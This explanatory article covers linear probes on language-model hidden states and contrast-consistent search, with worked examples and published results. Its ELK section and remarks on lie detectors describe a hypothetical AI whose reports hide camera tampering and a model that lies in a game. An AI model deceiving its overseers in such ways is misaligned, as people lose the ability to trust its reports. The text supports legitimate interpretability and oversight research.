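# Reading a language model's beliefs from its hidden states: linear probes, contrast pairs and their limits

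## Hidden states, linear probes and beliefs that go unstated

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that do not appear in the output. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from these numbers whether a claim in the text is true, sometimes in cases where the model's own answer is wrong. If the method works, people might be able to use a probe to find out what a model "believes" independently of what it writes, which would help them check systems whose answers they cannot verify. Researchers disagree about how well the method works and about whether a language model believes anything at all.

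### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a starting vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does two things. Its attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Its feed-forward step, a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps work by addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based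 Language Models*:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector, typically thousands of numbers long, that a model produces for one token after one layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 320 hidden states for a ten-token sentence.

Of the 320 hidden states, only the one at the final layer and final token position directly produces the prediction of the next token, as Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) stress in *InnerThoughts*. A matrix turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. For a yes–no question asked without worked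 examples, the model's zero-shot output is whichever of "Yes" and "No" gets the higher probability.

The other hidden states affect the prediction only through attention, and some of the information in them is in a form that the output matrix cannot use. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a correction map for each layer to predict the model's eventual next token from that layer's hidden states. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the first layer's map ranked the eventual token first, out of roughly 100,000, about 20% of the time. The output matrix, applied directly to the hidden states, recovered almost nothing until the last layers. This makes it plausible that a hidden state can contain information that the model's output step would miss, though the evidence is about next-token information and not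 about truth.

### Why the output can depart from what the model encodes

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, engineers feed the model passages of human text and adjust its parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Neither stage directly rewards truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human approval may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

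The same training could still give a model information about what is true, because that information helps it predict text. A model can better continue both an encyclopedia article and a forum thread full of mistakes if it represents the facts and, separately, who tends to get them wrong. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix it.

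Asking a model what it believes may not be enough. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma (2024) explains that developers train models for performance without fully understanding how the models achieve it, and want a way to check a model's explanations without relying on more of its output.

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England found that a linear regression on a model's hidden states estimated economic statistics, such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets, more accurately than the model's own written answers did. However, the regression was fitted to true figures, so part of its advantage may come from that fitting and not from anything the model had already computed.

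### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truthfulness of language models in 2023, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The formula is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps the score s = w·h + b to the range from 0 to 1, with a score of zero giving 0.5. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and the probe's only input is h, not the text.

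To fit a labelled probe, researchers collect statements that people have marked true or false, run each one through the model, and save the hidden states. Two ways of choosing w are common. Logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. This loss is large for confident mistakes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, uses the same loss with the signs reversed. The other method requires no search. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w.

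An invented example with two-number hidden states shows how the two can differ. Suppose that the first number goes up by 1 if a sentence is true and down by 1 if it is false. Suppose also that both numbers go up by 2 if the sentence mentions a famous city and down by 2 if it mentions an obscure one.

| Statement | Hidden state | Difference of means, w = (2, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
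|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | score 6, p = 0.998 | score 1, p = 0.73 |
| Gaborone is in Botswana (true) | (−1, −2) | score −2, p = 0.12 | score 1, p = 0.73 |
| Paris is in Chile (false) | (1, 2) | score 2, p = 0.88 | score −1, p = 0.27 |
| Gaborone is in Chile (false) | (−3, −2) | score −6, p = 0.002 | score −1, p = 0.27 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), and b is zero by symmetry. A probe along this difference gets two of the four statements wrong, because fame affects its score more than truth does. Logistic regression, if run long enough, turns toward the direction (1, −1), along which fame cancels out, and classifies all four correctly.

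*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this kind of situation as a weakness of logistic regression. Truth in the example lies along (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the state for "Paris is in Chile" gives (3, 2), the state for "Paris is in France". Adding a multiple of (1, −1), the direction logistic regression finds, cannot do this. Logistic regression therefore classifies better here, but the difference of means better describes what changes inside the model when a false statement becomes a true one. For classifying data that resemble the training set, Marks and Tegmark also offer a corrected version of the difference-of-means probe, σ(w·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their class averages. The correction discounts directions in which the states vary for reasons unrelated to truth.

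In real models the two methods usually score about the same. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted both on the same fifty labelled questions, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their accuracies differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The choice of what to subtract affected accuracy far more. Subtracting the hidden state for a question alone from the state for the same question with its correct answer gave a direction that was very consistent across questions but mostly reflected whether any answer was present. In Gemma-2-2B, using this direction to pick answers on a multiple-choice science test gave 27.6% accuracy. Subtracting the states for wrong answers instead raised this to 66.5%.

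### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of statements that land on the correct side of a cut-off, normally p = 0.5. It depends on b, so a probe with a good direction can have low accuracy if its cut-off is badly placed. AUROC avoids this because it depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains four true–false pairs, and the difference-of-means probe ranks three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75 although its accuracy is only 50%. When Armstrong and colleagues used their probe to score single question-and-answer pairs, its AUROC was 0.693, so a correct answer outranked an incorrect one about seven times in ten.

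The wording of a dataset can give the labels away, so random guessing is not always the right baseline for a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only the words and not the hidden states. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish translations. The floor for this test was 0.49, and the published probes for the two larger models both scored 0.97, so surface wording cannot explain the probes' accuracy.

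A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 are true. The probe in the logistic regression column gives 0.73 to statements that are all true, so it is underconfident. Multiplying its weights by five raises the figure to 0.99 without changing accuracy or AUROC, so neither measure shows whether p can be treated as a probability. Even a well-calibrated probe trained on labels may not match the model's credence, its own degree of belief, because the probe is fitted to how often statements are true. If a model were systematically overconfident, a probe fitted to the truth would correct for that overconfidence.

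### Which layer, and which token

In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "Paris" in "Paris is in Chile" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. Most researchers therefore read a state at or near the end. Marks and Tegmark chose which state to read by experiment. They gave the model a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If a swap pushed the output toward "TRUE", that state evidently mattered to the answer. The states that mattered were at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop and the very end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark settled on the full stop because states at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China"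 together whether true or false. For longer, free-form answers, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, read the states at the tokens that spell out the exact answer.

Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trial. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to outputs, follows a typical procedure. It fits one logistic regression per layer on the last token's hidden state, then keeps the layer with the best AUROC on held-out development data. Picking the best of thirty layers on the test set would inflate the result. Middle layers tend to work best. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked there in every model and dataset it covers, and Armstrong and colleagues found their best layers between 56% and 70% of the way up. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but the middle layers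 did better for two of their models.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in probes comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed plan, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the plan that looks best to them. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond in place. These look as good as plans that keep the diamond safe, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the footage correctly. The problem is to train the system to report that latent knowledge.

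The obvious approach is to add a second output, a "reporter", that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply training answers only for situations simple enough to be sure about, and two quite different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the footage. Suppose the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, and a hacked camera shows the same picture in both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes that the human simulator gives identical answers in the two worlds. Training therefore gives the honest reporter, the direct translator, no advantage over the simulator, and if the human labellers ever make a mistake, the simulator fits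 the data better.

A labelled probe is a very simple reporter, and it has the same difficulty. People label the statements they are sure of, so a probe that tracks what a person would mark as true fits the labels at least as well as one that tracks what the model takes to be true. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case anyone could construct. Burns and colleagues took an experimental approach and dropped the labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe only to give consistent and confident outputs for a claim and its negation.

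### A working sense of belief

One established way to measure a person's credence in a claim is to pay them for forecasts by a rule such as the Brier score. A person who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, so someone who is 70% sure does best on average by announcing 0.7. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that this fails for language models, which cannot receive the money and may have no reason to want it. But researchers can read and alter every hidden state in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for something that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out its output.

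From here on, "belief" means an internal state that both tracks whether a claim is true and guides the model's behaviour. Both conditions are necessary, because a hidden state might let a probe separate true from false statements without affecting what the model does. Another state might strongly affect the output but track what the user would like to hear. High accuracy on a labelled test set is evidence only for the first condition. Herrmann and Levinstein also give formal conditions, but this rough definition is enough to see what a probe would have to find.

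Some critics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans came to track the truth in many domains as a means to that end. The reply shows only that beliefs are possible in language models, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that models may have none.

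It is still an open question whether probes find states of this kind. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested newer detectors on models with known hidden beliefs and concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

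## How contrast-consistent search reads a credence from a claim and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in December 2022, was one of the early methods that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. It relies on the rule that if a claim is true, its negation is false. CCS searches a model's hidden states for a direction that fits this rule across many questions. It uses neither labels nor the model's own answers.

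### Building contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that give mutually exclusive answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The answers don't have to be yes and no. To classify a film review, Burns and colleagues ask whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, then end one text with "positive" and the other with "negative".

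Some tasks have more than two possible answers. News articles, for example, could belong to any of four topics, so each question paired the correct topic with a wrong one drawn at random. Whoever wrote the question therefore had to know the correct topic, although the probe never received that information.

The model processes each text in the pair separately, and the researchers save the hidden state at the last token. A hidden state reflects the question's subject, length, style and much more. Pairing the texts keeps nearly all of this the same, so a probe that compares the two hidden states can ignore it.

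### Removing the effect of the answer word

The two texts in a pair still differ in two ways. One is true and the other false, and one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model certainly represents which word it has just read, so CCS tries to remove the effect of the word by averaging the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtracting that average from each one. It does the same separately for the "No" texts.

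In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the text ends in "Yes" and −3 if it ends in "No".

| Text | Hidden state | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes (false) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
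| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No (true) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |

Without the subtraction, a probe could put all its weight on the second number, which marks whether a text says "Yes" or "No". It would then give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. These outputs are consistent and confident, but they amount to answering "yes" to every question. The subtraction prevents this by setting the second number to zero for every text, which leaves truth as the only thing the probe can find.

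Subtracting the mean works only if the right answers are mixed. If "yes" were correct for every question, each "Yes" text would have the state (1, 3), and subtracting the mean would leave (0, 0), which removes the information about truth as well as the information about the answer word. Burns and colleagues did not have this problem because they balanced the right answers in each dataset. They also rescaled the hidden states, but they note in an earlier version of the paper that only the subtraction is needed for CCS to work at all.

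Real hidden states vary in more ways than the table shows. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after removing the answer word's average effect may not be knowledge.

### The two losses

The probe has the same form as a labelled one, p = σ(w·h + b), and applies the same w and b to both texts in a pair. Write p(yes) for its output on the "Yes" text and p(no) for its output on the "No" text. Each is meant to be the probability that the text is true. For each pair, Burns and colleagues compute

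consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Training looks for the w and b that minimise the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, which makes the total loss 0.05. The table compares this with other outputs, and its last column gives the probe's final probability that "yes" is correct.

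| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither loss is enough alone. A probe whose weights are all zero outputs 0.5 for every text, which brings the consistency loss to zero because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. The confidence loss penalizes this degenerate solution by 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would bring the confidence loss to zero. The total reaches zero only when one text gets 1 and the other gets 0. Burns and colleagues also describe the confidence loss as a second rule of logic, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false.

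A probe that ignores its input can achieve a loss slightly below 0.25. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, calculates that the best constant output is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.2. A probe with a loss above 0.2 on new questions is therefore less "truth-like", by the method's own standard, than one that outputs 0.4 for every text.

A coherent believer who was 70% sure would report the outputs in the row with 0.7 and 0.3, but their loss is 0.09, while complete certainty has a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes outputs toward 0 and 1 whether or not the model is sure, and nothing in the method makes an output of 0.85 equal the model's degree of belief. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made. In practice the loss also favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, according to *LLM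 Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025).

The search starts from random weights and can settle on a poor probe, so Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. EleutherAI, a research group that built on the method, warns that results vary widely between runs, datasets and models, and that finding a good probe may take many trials.

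### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, p(yes) and 1 − p(no) both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". They can differ because the loss only discourages inconsistency. CCS takes their average, which in the example is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and answers "yes" if it is above 0.5.

The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(yes) is greater than p(no), so the answer depends only on which text scores higher, and the constant b doesn't affect it. A probe could give 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", in effect classifying both as true, and still produce the correct answer.

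This happens in real models. A histogram in the original paper shows the probe's outputs for one dataset clustered near 0 and 1, but Roger learned from the authors that it plots the training questions. On test questions from the same dataset, Roger's replication shows an extra bump around 0.5, where the probe often called both texts true or both false. The test loss was sometimes above 0.2. Accuracy stayed high because the right text usually still scored higher. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found something that behaves like a probability.

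### Which group is the true one?

CCS can sort texts into two groups with opposite truth values, but its loss does not determine which group is true. If the outputs in the example are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the answer is 0.15 instead of 0.85. More generally, reversing the sign of b and of every weight turns each output p into 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged if the probe is perfectly consistent. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call the missing last step, identifying the true group, "truth-disambiguation".

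Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and reported the better accuracy. This uses one bit from the test labels. It also means that CCS can never score below 50%, whereas the model's own output can, because a written "Yes" has a fixed meaning.

Choosing whichever orientation of a probe scores better adds only about two percentage points to the accuracy of coin-flip guesses on 400 test questions. It adds far more for randomly chosen directions, because many of them partly line up with the right answers or the wrong ones, and those that line up with the wrong ones can be reversed. Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. The trained probes did better, but Roger argues that the baseline they should have to beat is this score rather than 50%.

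Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell without labels which of CCS's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Cats are reptiles" in the other. One must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that sentence in is the false group. Joining the two claims with "or" instead gives a statement that must be true. Burns and colleagues did not use this method in their experiments. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

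The remedy works only if the probe can handle compound statements, and the evidence on that is mixed. *CCS on compound sentences* describes a test on Llama 3 70B, using correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on single answers were about 76% accurate on single answers, 75% on pairs joined by "and", and 61% on pairs joined by "or". Random probes scored 57% on "and" and 55% on "or". To choose the sign, the probe only has to classify most compound statements correctly, so 75% may be enough for "and", provided that the probe does not systematically call such statements true.

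*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for training these probes, handles the sign with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one fitted number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the probe. Researchers ordinarily fit both numbers to labelled examples, and the labels then determine the sign. A few easy labelled questions would usually be enough. The sign is one bit of information, far less than people provide when they label the training data for a supervised probe.

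### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all from 2021 or earlier. GPT-J writes text one token at a time, as current chatbots do. T5 and two models derived from it, UnifiedQA and T0, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and were trained to fill in blanks in text.

The ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, physical common sense, and questions about whether one sentence implies another. Most supplied 1,000 examples, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and each example appeared in about nine wordings.

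Burns and colleagues compared CCS mainly with the model's zero-shot output. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated this output by moving the cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions directly, so the researchers fine-tuned each to judge whether one sentence implies another and took its answers from those judgments. They used a logistic regression trained on the correct labels as a ceiling on accuracy.

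| Model | Calibrated zero-shot output | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 (left out of the average) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

CCS beat the calibrated output by four points on average, which was surprising for a method that uses neither labels nor the model's answers. But the gain varied widely between models. It was 12.7 points on T5, and the average without T5 was about 1.9. CCS did worse than the calibrated output on RoBERTa, by 2.2 points, and on T0, by 12.9.

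Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. That gave its output an unfair advantage, so the exclusion is reasonable, but including T0 shrinks the headline lead to 1.2 points.

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated output and the labelled probe, whose score is the ceiling. The remaining gap shows how much information CCS missed, though part of it may reflect things that labels teach about a particular task and that have little to do with the model's beliefs. Methods without labels have since done better in another setting. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues report one that draws skills out of pretrained models and is competitive with training on human labels.

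CCS accuracy also varied less when the wording of a question changed. Its standard deviation across wordings was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the model's calibrated output.

### Is the probe just reading the answer?

Some of what CCS finds is common to quite different tasks, rather than a quirk of each dataset. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on another, even when the two used different answer words. In most cases it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset's own questions. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately for each. Roger later trained a single probe on several datasets at once, in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and found no significant loss of accuracy.

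CCS might also be recovering the answer the model is about to give. Burns and colleagues tested this with a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. They put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, ahead of an Amazon review, and read the hidden state at the end, where the model had no reason to predict the answer. A classifier built from the model's outputs at that position reached 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%. This is good evidence that hidden states can hold information about the right answer that is missing from the output, at least for review sentiment.

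The direction is also easy to find. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although this varied greatly between datasets. Burns and colleagues also tried dropping the two losses. They subtracted one normalised hidden state in each pair from the other, found the direction along which these differences vary most, and split the pairs by which side of zero they fell on. This gave an average accuracy of 70.1%. Looking instead for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters gave 70.2%. Both are close to the 71.2% of CCS, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the losses add little. Farquhar and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

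### The misleading prefix

In the experiment closest to the original aim, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly. Language models tend to continue text the way it began, so after a series of wrong answers a model might give another, even if its hidden states represent the correct one. They placed absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon and one that gave the square root of banana as 42.

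UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's output got worse but the information the probe used stayed intact, as one would hope if the probe tracks knowledge stored in the model rather than its output.

UnifiedQA was the only model that the prefix misled much. The output accuracy of the other five fell by at most 2.8 points, and two of them did slightly better with the prefix. In DeBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.4%, more than the output's, which fell from 76.3% to 75.5%. Because the prefix hardly misled five of the six models, the experiment can show little about how CCS behaves when models are misled.

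Even for UnifiedQA, it is unclear what the prefix did. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the model's answers rather than led it to imitate false ones. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's top tokens without the prefix were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, the top tokens were unrelated to the review, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. But irrelevant numbers look more like a sign of disruption than of lying, and 70.9% of the model's answers were still correct with the prefix.

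The result also depends on which hidden states the probe uses. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix cut its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output itself. So the prefix disturbed only the later hidden states, and a probe trained on those can lose accuracy along with the model's answers. This fits the researchers' view that intermediate layers are more robust.

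### Why truth should stand out

Burns and colleagues say the method requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and that actually does so while processing the text. They say it is not clear when these conditions hold. They also did not test models that lie on purpose, because they knew of no suitable test. They had in mind an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceiving other players. Such a system might represent internally that it was lying, and a probe's output might then contradict what the system said.

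That hope rests on an argument about why a search without labels should find truth rather than something else that hidden states represent. Truth is useful for predicting text, and it also has a structure that most features lack, because a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. The topic of a question is the same whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", so a probe for topic would give both texts about the same probability, and equal probabilities give a loss of at least 0.2. The same goes for length, style, language and anything else that the two texts share. To get a low loss, a feature has to take opposite values on the two texts even after CCS has removed the average effect of the answer word.

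Truth passes this test, and Burns and colleagues thought that few other features in a language model would. If so, a direction that passes is probably the model's own representation of truth. But a low loss does little to identify which feature the probe has found if many features pass. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* recounts later work that gave both proofs and experiments in which CCS finds features other than truth.

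## What the contrast-pair objective rewards

The argument that CCS should find truth relies on the logic of negation, but only the consistency loss requires a claim and its negation to have opposite values. If most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs or the confidence loss, that logic explains little of the method's success.

### What the pairs contribute

The simplest test is to keep the pairs and drop both losses. Burns and colleagues did this by using only the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states vary most (the top principal component). Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that this method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original results, a figure that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite.

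The percentage makes the two methods look a little closer than they are, because guessing scores 50%. The principal component scores 20.1 points above guessing and CCS scores 21.2 points above it, so the principal component achieves about 95% of CCS's gain. Both averages also leave out T0, the model on which the principal component fell furthest behind CCS, scoring 65.3% against 77.6%.

In later tests, neither method was clearly better overall. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, ran both on five datasets, using hidden states from three models. The principal component averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.1%. CCS scored 50.0% on news topics in DeBERTa, compared with 82.5% for the principal component, but 94.0% on Amazon reviews in UnifiedQA's decoder, where the principal component scored 76.8%.

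The two methods also tend to give the same answers to individual questions. Two unrelated methods that were each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues checked, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. The researchers infer that the consistency condition does little, because the principal-component method doesn't use it.

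That last step is not quite right, as a short derivation by EleutherAI shows. Write a for the score w·h of the "Yes" text and b for the score of the "No" text. The principal-component method looks for the direction that maximises the variance of a − b, and

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

The right-hand side is large if both scores vary a lot, or if one tends to be high when the other is low. The second condition, negative covariance, is a loose form of negation consistency. So Emmons's comparison shows that researchers can replace the two losses with something simpler, but it doesn't show that they can remove the opposition between the two texts.

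### Removing one loss at a time

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem trained probes on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B using both losses together, the confidence loss alone, and the consistency loss alone. The table gives average accuracy over random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
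| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence loss alone does nearly as well as the full method, even though Burns and colleagues added it only to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to every text. The loss that expresses the logic of negation is close to useless alone.

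Schouten and Bloem checked whether other ways of preventing this trivial solution would be enough. A probe gives 0.5 everywhere if its weights are all zero, so they fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. It also gives 0.5 everywhere if the weight vector points in a direction along which the training states do not vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer training texts than numbers in a hidden state, so Schouten and Bloem removed them. With both changes, probes trained on the consistency loss alone still scored only 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out the trivial solution.

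The experiment covered only datasets on which CCS already worked well. It can't show that confidence alone would be enough on harder ones.

### Why confidence favours high variance

For an output to be close to 0 or 1, the score w·h has to be far from zero. If the length of w is fixed, this is possible only when w points in a direction along which the hidden states are widely spread. The confidence loss therefore favors directions of high variance.

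The consistency loss can be near zero even along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. Every score along that direction is near zero, so every output is near 0.5. The two outputs for each pair add up to almost exactly 1, but they carry no information about the answer.

Schouten and Bloem measured the cosine similarity between the trained probes and the principal components of the hidden states for film reviews. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average similarity of over 0.5 with the first component. Probes trained on consistency alone were nearly perpendicular to the leading components.

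A toy case shows what each loss selects. Suppose a "Yes" text has the hidden state (t, s) and the matching "No" text has (−t, s). Here t is 1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if it is not, while s is 3 or −3 and represents something the two texts share, such as whether a review is long or short. All four combinations of t and s are equally common, so both group means are zero and subtracting them changes nothing.

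The original confidence loss rewards only outputs near 0. Schouten and Bloem use a corrected version from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues that treats 0 and 1 alike. It is the square of the smallest distance between either of the two outputs and 0 or 1. For weight vectors of length 1 and b = 0, the losses are as follows.

| Pairs | Direction of w | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
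| s is the same in both texts | t, w = (1, 0) | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| s is the same in both texts | s, w = (0, 1) | 0.819 | 0.002 | 0.821 |
| s flips along with the answer | t, w = (1, 0) | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| s flips along with the answer | s, w = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the first two rows, the confidence loss alone would select s, because s varies three times as widely as t. But a probe along s gives both texts 0.95 or both texts 0.05, and the consistency loss penalizes pairs of outputs that don't add up to 1. The total loss is lower for t, so CCS finds the right answer.

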